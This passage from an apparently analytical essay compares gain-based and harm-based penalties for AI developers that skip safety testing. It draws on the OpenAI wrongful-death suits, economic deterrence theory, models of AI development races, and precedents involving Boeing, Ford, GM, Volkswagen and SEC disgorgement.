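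The complaint quotes Altman defending OpenAI's general approach to safety at a conference in April 2025. He pointed to the company's track record and said it learned to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

A judge has since coordinated the Raines' case with about a dozen similar ones, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that he put the cases on hold until a trial judge was available. In October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that an advocacy group representing other plaintiffs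 expected four new cases to join the coordinated proceeding, and that eight states had filed separate suits that same week, also alleging insufficient safety testing.

The Raines' lawyers allege that releasing GPT-4o led to Adam's death and to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion in less than a year. A sanction equal to that rise would be $214 billion, but the rise can't measure what OpenAI gained from the missing weeks of testing, even if every allegation about the launch is true.

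The main problem is that this estimate compares OpenAI before the launch with OpenAI afterwards. A court would need to compare releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 with releasing it later that year, after the planned tests. OpenAI would have had the model in both cases. By the time investors valued the company at $300 billion, the delay might have made little difference to its valuation.

A valuation also reflects everything investors expect from a company, including its other products and models it has not yet built. The gain to shareholders was $2.14 billion if the early launch caused 1% of the rise, but $214 million if it caused 0.1%. A court cannot tell from the valuations alone which percentage is right.

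Part of an increase like this may also be money that investors have just put in. If a company worth $90 billion raises another $10 billion, its valuation after the deal is $100 billion, but nobody is $10 billion richer. A valuation is also an estimate of future profits, so a court that took away the whole increase would be charging the company for profits it has not made and may never make.

OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence. If it did plan a later release, it may have had a test budget and a revenue forecast for that date, and a court could compare that forecast with the one for May 13. Emails about the change might show what executives expected to gain by launching a day before Google's event, such as publicity or keeping particular customers. Sales records could then show how much of that gain OpenAI received, after subtracting what users were already paying for its older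 models.

A court would also have to decide which tests were missing. The complaint cites OpenAI's later safety report on GPT-5 as evidence that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. On those tests, GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges, the model scored 73.5%.

If this interpretation is right, several more months of single-question tests might not have revealed the problem. Longer test conversations might have, and OpenAI could perhaps have run some during the week it had. In that case, skipping them would have saved little money and no time. As in the cheap-test variant, OpenAI would have gained very little from the shortcut, however much harm followed.

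## What gain-based and harm-based sanctions do to a developer's incentives

Suppose a regulator solves these problems and establishes that the developer in the main case gained exactly $200 million by skipping its tests. The developer might deserve to lose that amount, but this penalty would do little to stop other developers from taking the same shortcut. They would know that the regulator misses most such cases and that, if caught, they would lose only what they had gained.

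### Deterrence and desert

A sanction deters by changing what people do next, but whether someone deserves it depends on what they have already done. Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Fairness of Sanctions*, give the example of double parking that does $10 of harm. If officials catch one offender in 1,000, a $10,000 fine makes offenders pay $10 on average, which matches the harm and costs little to enforce. But many people would think even a $100 fine was unfair. Polinsky and Shavell treat this sense of fairness as a preference to weigh against the fine's other effects, so the best fine is a compromise between what seems fair and what deters. A retributivist would object that a fine can be undeserved even if the public likes it.

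A punishment can also be deserved without deterring anyone. Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, cites Immanuel Kant's view that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons.

Economists disagree about what deterrence should achieve. Hylton explains that Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham wanted punishment to remove the prospect of gain from crime. In 1968 Gary Becker proposed instead that offenders pay for the harm they do. A railway that has to pay for its accidents will cancel services that do more harm than good but keep the rest. Taking away the railway's profits would leave it no reason to run any trains.

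Becker's approach suits useful activities with harmful side effects, and releasing AI models is plausibly one of them. Skipping a required test is different if legislators have decided that the test is worth the delay, because they will want every developer to run it. But a testing rule may not fit every model. If some models need only four weeks of testing, a harm-based sanction would let their developers stop early and pay for the small extra risk.

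### When a shortcut stops paying

A developer that cares only about its average profit will skip the tests if its gain is larger than the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The shortcut therefore stops paying when

sanction × chance of sanction > gain, or sanction > gain ÷ chance of sanction.

In the main case, $200 million ÷ 0.25 = $800 million, so the sanction has to be more than $800 million.

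| Sanction | What the developer pays on average | What it keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (the gain) | $50 million | $150 million |
| $400 million (the expected harm ÷ 0.25) | $100 million | $100 million |
| $800 million (the gain ÷ 0.25) | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $250 million | A loss of $50 million |

In the cheap-test variant, any penalty over $800,000 is enough to deter the developer, because the shortcut would gain it only $200,000. A gain-based sanction can therefore deter a very dangerous shortcut even though the size of the sanction barely reflects how bad the shortcut was.

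Even if the regulator caught every developer that took a safety shortcut, taking back the exact gain would only make them break even. Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, points out that lawyers often call disgorgement a powerful deterrent when other consequences, such as legal fees and bad publicity, provide part of the deterrence.

Huang argues that sanctions that only take back the gain can still be part of a policy that deters, if the sanctions in other cases are larger. Suppose a consumer agency usually fines sellers of herbal supplements more than they make from false claims, but sometimes only takes back their profits. A dishonest seller would break even in some cases and lose money in the others, so it would expect to lose money overall. Similarly, a regulator that catches every shortcut could take back the gain when the harm is too hard to measure and impose a harm-based sanction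 in other cases. This mixture would deter the developer in the cheap-test variant but not in the main case, where the developer would sometimes break even and otherwise pay $100 million for a gain of $200 million.

The $800 million figure assumes that the developer can pay and knows its chance of being caught. A smaller fine might deter a developer that is especially afraid of large losses, while one close to bankruptcy might ignore the fine because it has little left to lose. The regulator can reduce the fine needed by inspecting more often. If it caught half of all shortcuts, any fine over $400 million would be enough.

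That last possibility also appeals to retributivists. The developer gained $200 million, and the other $600 million of the penalty was added because the regulator would probably have missed the shortcut. It is hard to see how a developer deserves a heavier punishment because the regulator has too few inspectors.

Bentham also saw a danger that a severe penalty for a lesser offense would remove the reason to avoid a worse one. Hylton's example is a purse snatcher who faces execution whether or not he kills his victim, and so has no reason to leave a witness alive. An AI regulator would make a similar mistake if it charged $800 million for skipping any part of an eight-week test. A developer that had already skipped one week would have no reason to complete the other seven. A sanction based on the gain partly avoids this, since skipping one week usually gains the developer less than skipping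 eight.

### Why paying for the harm may not be enough

Suppose instead that the developer always has to pay for the harm its shortcut causes, and can afford to. It will pay $100 billion if the disaster happens and nothing otherwise, or $100 million on average. Since the shortcut gains it $200 million, it will still skip the tests.

The gain is twice the expected harm, but that doesn't make this the right result on Becker's approach, because $120 million of the gain is profit that rivals would otherwise have made. Society doesn't become richer when a customer's payment goes to one company instead of another.

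| Effect of skipping the tests | Developer | Rivals | Public | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cost saved | +$20 million | | | +$20 million |
| Extra profit not taken from rivals | +$60 million | | | +$60 million |
| Profit taken from rivals | +$120 million | −$120 million | | 0 |
| Expected harm | | | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Total | +$200 million | −$120 million | −$100 million | −$20 million |

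Running the tests costs society $80 million and avoids $100 million of expected harm, so the developer should run them. It won't, because they cost the developer $200 million. Making it compensate the public shifts the $100 million loss to the developer, but the developer is still better off skipping the tests, and society still loses $20 million.

This conclusion assumes that rivals lose exactly what the developer takes from them, that the other $60 million of profit represents something of real value, and that customers gain nothing from the early release beyond what they pay for. If eight extra weeks with a better model were worth more than $20 million to them, society would be better off without the tests. The same would be true if the expected harm were $70 million instead of $100 million, and nobody could estimate the chance of a disaster precisely enough to rule that out.

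One solution is to make the developer pay for its rivals' losses as well. It would then pay $220 million on average, just enough to deter it. But courts rarely order such payments. A gain-based sanction avoids this problem because it counts the $120 million whether or not anybody had a right to it. However, it would also deter shortcuts that leave society better off, so it sets the right penalty only if the testing rule is worth enforcing.

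Harm-based liability deters even less if the developer can't pay for the disaster. A company with $30 billion can't lose more than $30 billion, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion bill costs it only $30 million on average.

### Dividing the gain by the chance of liability

Cooter and Porat's *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents* (2015) proposes a rule that resembles the deterrence formula. Someone who failed to take a precaution would pay what he gained by not taking it, divided by the probability of being held liable. Cooter and Porat regard this as the minimum liability that gives him an adequate reason to be careful. In the main case, it comes to $800 million.

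Dividing the gain by the probability of harm matters because risks usually cause harm only some of the time. Suppose a person gains $100 by taking a risk that has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If he has to give up the $100 only when the harm occurs, he pays $50 on average and takes the risk. If he has to pay $200 instead ($100 divided by 50%), he pays $100 on average and has nothing to gain.

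Cooter and Porat distinguish three forms of their damages, which require different information but have the same effect on the person deciding whether to take care. A court can therefore choose the form that fits its evidence. The effect can be the same because that person compares his gain with the average amount he expects to pay, and many combinations of amount and probability produce the same average.

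Huang describes two ways to apply this idea to a risk that rarely causes harm. A court could add up the gains from every time the injurer took the risk, including the times nobody was hurt, or it could multiply the gain from one occasion to reach about the same total. If developers took the shortcut in the main case 1,000 times, they would gain $200 billion and cause one disaster on average. Dividing the $200 million gain from one shortcut by the 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster gives the same $200 billion.

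That is what the developer would have to pay if it were liable only when the disaster happened. If victims could prove the connection to the missing tests in only a quarter of disasters, the amount would rise to $800 billion. A regulator that penalises the missing tests themselves, whether or not anything goes wrong, needs a penalty of only slightly more than $800 million. The penalty can be a thousand times smaller because the regulator doesn't have to wait for a 1-in-1,000 event.

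Cooter and Porat say that the damages they propose are smaller than compensation. This is true when a precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, as negligence cases usually assume. It is false in the main case, where $200 billion is twice the cost of the disaster. The precaution is worthwhile for society, but it costs the developer more than the expected harm because most of what the developer gains by skipping it comes from rivals.

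The proposal works much better in the cheap-test variant. Dividing $200,000 by 1 in 1,000 gives $200 million, which a large developer could probably pay. Compensation would be $100 billion, and the threat of it loses some of its deterrent effect if the developer would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

Cooter and Porat expect the smaller amount to lead injurers to do more of the risky activity and victims to do less. A developer that owes $200 million after a $100 billion disaster has enough reason to run the test, but too little reason to consider whether to release the model at all, since a tested model may still be dangerous. Users who know they would recover only a fraction of their losses have more reason to rely on the model less.

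### How small errors undo deterrence

The strongest economic argument against gain-based sanctions is that even a small underestimate of the gain can leave a harmful act profitable. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) imagine a person who gains $1,000 from a harmful act, which a court mistakenly values at $950 when setting the sanction. If he can foresee the mistake, he will commit the act and keep $50, whether it does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If he instead had to pay for $200,000 of harm, the court could get the amount badly wrong and still deter him.

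In a simulation of one million people, each person's gain and the harm they caused varied independently between $1 and $100. The court could misjudge each figure by up to $1, and people knew about its errors in advance. Basing liability on the gain reduced the total benefit to society by 32% compared with a court that made no mistakes, while basing it on the harm reduced the benefit by less than 1%. Even when the court could misjudge the harm by up to $25, harm-based liability reduced the benefit by only 4%.

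Gain-based liability did so badly because about a third of the estimates of the gain were too low, and an estimate even a dollar too low made the act profitable. Underestimating the harm changes the decisions only of people whose gain is close to the harm, so letting them go ahead does little net damage.

A 10% error has the same effect on the hypothetical developer. The amounts in the table are what the developer pays on average, assuming the regulator raises each sanction to make up for the cases it misses.

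| What sets the sanction, underestimated by 10% | Main case (gain of $200 million) | Cheap-test variant (gain of $200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The gain | Pays $180 million and skips the tests | Pays $180,000 and skips the test |
| The expected harm | Pays $90 million and skips the tests | Pays $90 million and runs the test |
| The expected harm plus rivals' losses | Pays $198 million and skips the tests | Pays $90 million and runs the test |

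The cheap-test variant strongly supports Polinsky and Shavell's argument. If the regulator underestimates the gain by $20,000, a gain-based sanction leads the developer to expose the public to an expected loss of $100 million. A harm-based sanction would still deter the developer even if the regulator underestimated the harm by 99%.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument doesn't help harm-based sanctions in the main case. They measure social welfare by adding up everyone's gains and subtracting the harm, which is reasonable if an injurer's gain isn't somebody else's loss, but here most of the developer's gain is its rivals' loss. Once the regulator includes those losses in the harm, the harm-based sanction works with perfect information but fails by $2 million after a 10% error, so it is nearly as sensitive to error as the gain-based one.

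As a remedy, Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the gain plus a margin for error. They think this could be better than harm-based liability when courts impose liability only for negligence, because smaller sanctions cost less to administer. A regulator that underestimated the gain by 10% would have to add a little over 11% to its estimate to deter the developer. If it added 50%, it could underestimate the gain by almost a third and still deter the developer.

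Real errors could easily be larger. A regulator that counted only avoided testing costs would have to multiply its estimate by more than ten. It could also misjudge how often it catches offenders. If the true chance were one in five instead of one in four, an $800 million sanction would cost the developer $160 million on average, leaving it $40 million ahead.

Setting the sanction too high is less worrying if developers should never skip the tests. But it would give a developer that might miss a test by accident reason to spend too much on avoiding mistakes, and a high enough sanction would exceed what even a deliberate offender deserves.

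### What penalties do in models of AI races

These calculations treat the developer's gain as fixed, but it depends on what rivals do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a race to the bottom, which researchers have studied using formal models where being safer means being slower.

An influential early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman has no regulator. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses how much safety work to do, and more of it slows progress. The winner's safety level determines the chance of a disaster. Each competitor cuts its safety work to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

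In later models, unsafe developers have something to lose. In *To regulate or not* (2019), they move faster and save money but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out a developer is unsafe and refuse to use its product. In each round, developers share the market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as its one safe rival gets 60% of the market, compared with 50% if both are safe. If customers found out more than one time in six, its average share would fall below 50%. It would then have no advantage in the round, ignoring the cost of safety work and any prize for winning the whole race.

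A penalty can also take away time instead of money. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), punishment slows unsafe developers down, which generally reduces unsafe behaviour. But when the risk is low compared with the speed gained, very efficient punishment holds back innovation that would have benefited everyone. A regulator could similarly order a developer to withdraw an untested model for eight weeks. It wouldn't have to work out what the developer's lead was worth, but it would have to act before the developer had profited from it.

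People don't always respond to these incentives as a simple calculation predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They made fewer unsafe choices when the private risk of losing everything was highest, although the estimates of this effect are imprecise. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models followed more extreme strategies than people did in the same kind of race, where unsafe steps were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The result for human players suggests that a sanction large enough to deter a leading developer might not deter one that is losing and sees a shortcut as its only chance to catch up.

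Competition doesn't reduce safety in every model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which lose money when the language model makes mistakes such as giving unqualified legal advice. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive all the benefits. A legal minimum raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and may drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, which customers can notice and avoid, but not catastrophes.

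*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about catastrophes. It describes two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose deployment costs $9 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two competitors $100 billion. Each then has an expected loss of $10 billion from disaster, whichever one deploys first. Only the first to deploy pays the $9 billion and gets the value of a safe system, so each would rather be first if 90% of that value exceeds $9 billion, meaning a safe system is worth more than $10 billion. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change that threshold. For the two together, deployment is worthwhile only if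 a safe system is worth more than about $32 billion, because their combined expected loss of $20 billion also counts.

Tan proposes a private liability that falls only on the developer that deploys, equal to twice each competitor's loss from a disaster, or $200 billion in this example. Nobody could collect it after a large enough disaster, so the developer would have to deposit the money beforehand. The developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

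The required deposit may be much smaller than Tan calculates. Tan's formula multiplies the liability by the chance of disaster, but under the proposed rule a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses its deposit. A $20 billion deposit would then have the same effect as a $200 billion liability that had a 10% chance of having to be paid. Tan still warns that a developer might give up its deposit if losing the race meant losing everything, and also recommends sharing the prize between winner and loser.

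Tan's result depends on the assumption that a competitor can't make a disaster less likely by waiting. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each company's speed adds to the danger. The paper distinguishes two reasons companies go too fast, which are that they compete for a commercial prize and that each bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative case with three companies, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 5.8% under a common limit on the computing power they devote to making models more capable.

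Gan doesn't model fines, but removing the contest resembles a perfect gain-based sanction, and making each company bear all the danger it creates for the others resembles a perfect harm-based one. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common limit, while making companies bear the full danger closes 61%. If racing carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the first closes 69% and the second 80%. These results depend heavily on assumed inputs, and they count only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, not the public's. They suggest that neither kind of sanction is always better, and that removing the contest matters more when the race is more dangerous.

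A sanction also has to apply to every competitor. In Gan's 75% case, if one company slows to the common limit on its own, the other two reduce their research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a limit on all three would bring.

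## Gain-based sanctions in aviation, car making and securities law

Prosecutors and courts already base some sanctions on gains, but they rarely divide the gain by the chance of catching the offender. They usually pick a part of the gain they can document, then decide how much to add for the seriousness of the offence. The results vary widely, partly because the law often limits what they can add.

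### Boeing and the cost of simulator training

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. City A.M.'s *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* reports that Boeing gave details of MCAS to some staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but not to those who decided how much training pilots would need. If those staff had known, they might have required pilots to train in a full-flight simulator.

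Simulator training is expensive for airlines, so avoiding it made the plane easier to sell. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. One Boeing employee wrote in 2014 that a stricter training requirement would cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".

In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a criminal charge but drop it later if the company keeps its promises. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, which Fortune (2021) breaks down as follows.

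| Payment | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for airlines and other customers | $1.77 billion | 70% |
| Compensation for the families of crash victims | $500 million | 20% |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% |

According to City A.M., the penalty represents what Boeing saved by not implementing simulator training. It works out at about $704,000 for each person who died, but it was not based on the number of deaths or on any sales that Boeing won because airlines could avoid the training. The figure is an avoided cost, like those the EPA calculates for polluters, and it probably understates the gain for the same reason.

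A general rule of US federal law caps criminal fines like this one at twice the offender's gain from the crime, twice the financial loss to other people, or a fixed maximum in the statute, whichever is highest. For a company convicted of a serious federal crime, the fixed maximum is usually $500,000. The court can ignore the gain and the loss if working them out would complicate or prolong sentencing too much. Unless the company admits the gain or loss, prosecutors generally have to prove it to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, which would be hard for most of the $200 million in the main case.

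Federal sentencing guidelines then recommend a fine below that limit. They start with the gain, the loss the company recklessly or deliberately caused, or an amount from a table, whichever is largest. They multiply this by a number from 0.05 to 4 that depends mainly on the company's culpability. Prosecutors described Boeing's penalty as at the low end of the recommended range. It equalled the saving, so they had effectively multiplied the gain by one.

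A fine based on the loss could have been much larger. If the $1.77 billion for customers had counted as loss from the crime, the maximum would have been $3.54 billion. The deaths are harder to include because the rule refers to financial loss, but economists can price a risk of death using the extra pay workers accept for it. In an example from Viscusi (2015), *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, workers accept an extra $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, so a group of 10,000 receives $9.1 million for the one death expected among them. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure to decide which safety rules were worth their cost. At $9.1 million each, the 346 deaths come to about $3.1 billion, or 13 times Boeing's penalty.

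The victims' families objected that prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting them. In 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime, because they would not have died if Boeing had told the FAA the truth. But he did not undo the agreement. In June 2024 the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, asked prosecutors to seek a fine of up to $24.8 billion, which would have been possible only if the fine were calculated from the loss.

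By then the government had decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay another $243.6 million, Fortune (2024) reported. American Machinist's *Boeing Admits Guilt, Agrees to Fine* (2024) gives the maximum fine as $487.2 million, twice the original saving. Cassell called the plea agreement a sweetheart deal that hid the deadly consequences of the crime. O'Connor rejected it in December 2024, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor.

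In May 2025 prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case. According to a Boeing filing, the criminal penalty totals $487.2 million, half of which the company paid in 2021. Boeing also agreed to provide another $444.5 million for the families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that the agreement served the public interest. The families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

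The penalty therefore doubled, although nobody had found that Boeing gained more from deceiving the FAA. The increase is easier to justify as a response to breaking the agreement than as a better estimate of the gain. The fines were also just part of what the crashes cost Boeing. Fortune notes that regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and that cancelled orders and undelivered planes cost the company billions. A developer whose untested model causes no visible disaster would have no such losses to deter it from taking the shortcut again.

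### Ford's savings on the Pinto

In the Ford Pinto case, a jury seems to have taken away Ford's savings from a dangerous design. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The resulting fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury later awarded Grimshaw $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages.

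The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank could rupture at about 20 miles per hour. Several changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The court was reviewing a verdict against Ford, so it had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in Grimshaw's favour.

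The jury had also seen a 1971 report in which Ford engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to add protection costing $4 to $8 per car. Ford would save $10.9 million by waiting, according to the version the court quotes. The report covered other Ford cars as well as the Pinto. Viscusi quotes a Ford memo from a later case in Georgia, possibly the same report, which puts the saving from delay at $20.9 million and the lost profits from the whole fuel-system programme at $109 million.

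| Ford's estimate | Amount | The $125 million award compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from delay, in the California case | $10.9 million | 11.5 times as large |
| Saving from delay, in the Georgia case | $20.9 million | 6 times as large |
| Cost of the whole programme to profits | $109 million | 15% larger |

The jurors gave no reason for the amount in their verdict, but the last figure is close enough to suggest that they added a little to what Ford would have saved by abandoning the programme. The trial judge said the 1971 report might provide a rational basis for $125 million, but explicitly declined to suggest that the jury had used it.

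The judge also made Grimshaw choose between accepting $3.5 million in punitive damages and facing a new trial on them. His main reasons were that the original punitive award was 44 times the compensation and exceeded it by more than $122 million. Ford's gain might have explained the jury's figure, but the judge reduced it largely because it was so large compared with the victim's loss. The reduced award was less than a third of the smallest estimate of Ford's savings.

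The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduction, although it called the conduct of Ford's management "reprehensible in the extreme". It reasoned that an award large enough to affect the price of Ford's cars, and so its "competitive advantage", would deter. That is a sensible test, but $3.5 million was only about 0.36% of Ford's profit in 1976. The court miscalculated the percentage as about a twelfth of this. Its better reason for refusing to restore the larger award was that Ford might have to pay punitive damages to other victims of the same design.

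If one victim's lawsuit recovers a company's whole gain, the next victim can ask for the same money again, as could have happened if Grimshaw had received everything Ford saved. In *Johnson v. Ford Motor Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court considered a $10 million punitive award to buyers of a used car whose transmission repairs Ford had concealed. The buyers, whose compensation was $17,811.60, defended the award as a way to take back Ford's profits from similar sales across California. The court held that a jury could consider how widespread and profitable the practice was, but could not use one case to take away the profits Ford made from other customers.

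A user who sues over an untested AI model would probably face the same limit. The user could cite the developer's $200 million gain as evidence of how badly it behaved, but would have little chance of collecting it. A regulator is better placed to recover the whole gain because it can do so once, on behalf of everyone.

### Records that companies may stop keeping

In a different document, the most famous one about the Pinto, Ford compared $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits and valued each burn death at $200,000. Viscusi points out that this document concerned fires when cars rolled over, rather than rear-end collisions like the one in Grimshaw's case. He thinks Ford was right to compare costs and benefits but badly undervalued lives, because it used the sums courts awarded to bereaved families instead of what people would pay to reduce a risk of death.

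Viscusi also worries about what companies learned from the case. Juries punished Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) after seeing their safety calculations, and by the 2000s GM was telling staff to avoid words such as "defect". Lawsuits plausibly caused this change, though Viscusi offers this only as a hypothesis.

The later case of GM's faulty ignition switches shows that a company might pay little even when its gain and the harm are both large. In 2014 GM paid a $35 million fine, the highest the US road-safety regulator could impose, for failing to report the fault, while a recall would have cost about $100 million. GM counted 13 deaths, which Viscusi values at $118 million, and an administrator later accepted 50 death claims, worth $455 million on the same basis. GM paid another $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case, but a company that expected only the regulator's fine would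 have had little reason to report the fault.

AI developers might similarly stop writing down the forecasts that a regulator would need to estimate their gain. The regulator could require them to record why they shortened or cancelled a test, but making executives write down how much they expected to earn as a result would be much harder.

### Volkswagen's €5 million punishment

In June 2018 Volkswagen accepted a €1 billion fine from prosecutors in Braunschweig, Germany. Between 2007 and 2015 the company had sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. The prosecutors divided the fine into €5 million for the offence and €995 million to remove the economic benefit.

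Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences explains this division. Authorities can fine a company if its managers neglect their duty to supervise the business and employees break the law as a result. The Act limits the ordinary fine for this to €10 million if the managers acted intentionally and €5 million if they were negligent. But it also requires the fine, as a rule, to exceed the economic benefit, and lets authorities go beyond the limit if that is necessary.

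The €995 million portion of the fine was supposed to leave Volkswagen no better off than if it had obeyed the law, and only the remaining €5 million made it worse off. The fine covered 10.7 million vehicles, so the company paid €93 per vehicle to give up the benefit and 47 cents as punishment.

Volkswagen did not say how the prosecutors had calculated the €995 million. The prosecutors' spokesman had told Fortune (2016) that they were considering the advantage of using the software instead of expensive exhaust filters. If they kept to that approach, the €93 per car may represent the average saving on equipment and include nothing for cars that Volkswagen sold because it could advertise them as clean. €93 per car would be a surprisingly small benefit from a fraud that lasted eight years.

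Volkswagen had already agreed to pay $15.3 billion in the US, largely to remove about half a million cars from the road. The spokesman said the prosecutors could not reduce the German fine to account for this. That makes sense for the €5 million, since breaking German law is a separate offence. The reasoning is less clear for the part based on economic benefit, because a company can give up the same profit only once and the German fine covered cars sold in the US and Canada as well as elsewhere.

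Prosecutors in Munich used the same method a few months later against Audi, which belongs to Volkswagen. According to Volkswagen (2018), the €800 million fine again included €5 million for negligence, and the other €795 million was for the benefit. Audi and Volkswagen were therefore both punished with €5 million, although the prosecutors thought Volkswagen had gained €200 million more.

Davis could accept the same maximum penalty for the same offence, and the higher maximum for intentional offences. He would find it harder to justify a €5 million maximum for both a small company that neglects its supervision and a carmaker that sells more than ten million vehicles.

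### Profits from securities fraud

The SEC usually asks a court to take away a fraudster's profits and impose a separate fine. Courts have ordered fraudsters to give up their profits since the 1970s, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The U.S. Supreme Court restricted these orders in *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a case about a couple who raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors to build a cancer clinic in California. They never built it and spent most of the money on marketing and their own salaries.

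The trial court had ordered them to hand over almost the entire sum. The Supreme Court held that disgorgement must not exceed a wrongdoer's net profits, since taking more would be a penalty. It sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether some expenses, such as rent and medical equipment, were legitimate. It also held that the SEC must generally seek the money for victims, and doubted that a court could always make one wrongdoer give up profits that went to another.

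The rule about expenses matters for an AI developer, which might have spent $1 billion training the model and argue that its early sales produced no net profit. But the developer would have trained the model whether or not it ran the tests, so the shortcut didn't cause that expense. A court should subtract only the extra costs of the early release, such as the computing power used to serve customers during those eight weeks. The $180 million in extra profit in the main case is already net of these costs.

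In 2021 Congress gave the SEC a new statutory basis for disgorgement. Sidley's *Supreme Court Rules for SEC on Disgorgement Awards* (2026) explains that *Sripetch*, the 2026 case about cheap shares, arose under that provision. Ongkaruck Sripetch had agreed to a judgment against him but objected to paying. According to the law firm Katten, he argued that *Liu* required victims and that investors who had lost no money were not victims.

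Courts had disagreed about whether the SEC had to show financial loss. The federal appeals court that covers New York required it, while those that cover Boston and California did not, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The SEC's ability to recover the same profit could therefore depend on where it sued. Sripetch had treated financial loss as part of being a victim of fraud. The Supreme Court ended the disagreement by separating the two, so a victim can have a claim to the fraudster's profit without having lost money.

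This helps a regulator only if it can identify someone whom the defendant wronged. An investor who buys shares because of a lie is an obvious candidate, even if the shares later rise. An AI developer's customers may be in a similar position if it told them it had run a test that it skipped. Members of the public who never used the model would find it harder to show that the profit should go to them.

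The decision also leaves open whether defendants have a right to a jury. The US Constitution guarantees one for many claims that courts of law traditionally heard, but not for claims in courts of equity, which developed remedies such as taking back profits. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to ask whether modern disgorgement has become a remedy that requires a jury. If it has, jurors might have to estimate what a company would have earned by obeying the law. If AI cases had a similar requirement, jurors would have to decide which customers would have waited eight weeks for a tested model.

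Disgorgement alone can leave a wrongdoer ahead on average, but the SEC can add a fine. In court, it can generally seek a fine of up to the amount the defendant gained, or a fixed sum if that is larger. For insider trading, trading shares on confidential information, the fine can be up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided. An insider trader may therefore have to pay up to four times the gain, once through disgorgement and up to three times through the fine.

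### Adding an amount for gravity

In the main case, the insider-trading formula gives a total of $800 million, four times the gain, which happens to be exactly the amount at which the shortcut stops being profitable. The match is a coincidence of the invented figures, and the $600 million beyond the gain reflects the need for deterrence better than it reflects the danger of the model.

The table applies the rules to the main case and the cheap-test variant. It treats euros as dollars and assumes that skipping the tests is an intentional offence under each rule and that the disaster doesn't happen. The last row adds the expected harm to the gain, using Viscusi's idea that penalties for dangerous violations should reflect the expected deaths.

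| Rule | Most the developer could pay in the main case | Most it could pay in the cheap-test variant |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gain, or $500,000 if larger | $400 million | $500,000 |
| German fine, with a €10 million limit on the punishment | $210 million | $10 million |
| Four times the gain, as for insider trading | $800 million | $800,000 |
| Gain plus expected harm | $300 million | $100.2 million |
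| Amount at which the shortcut stops paying | $800 million | $800,000 |

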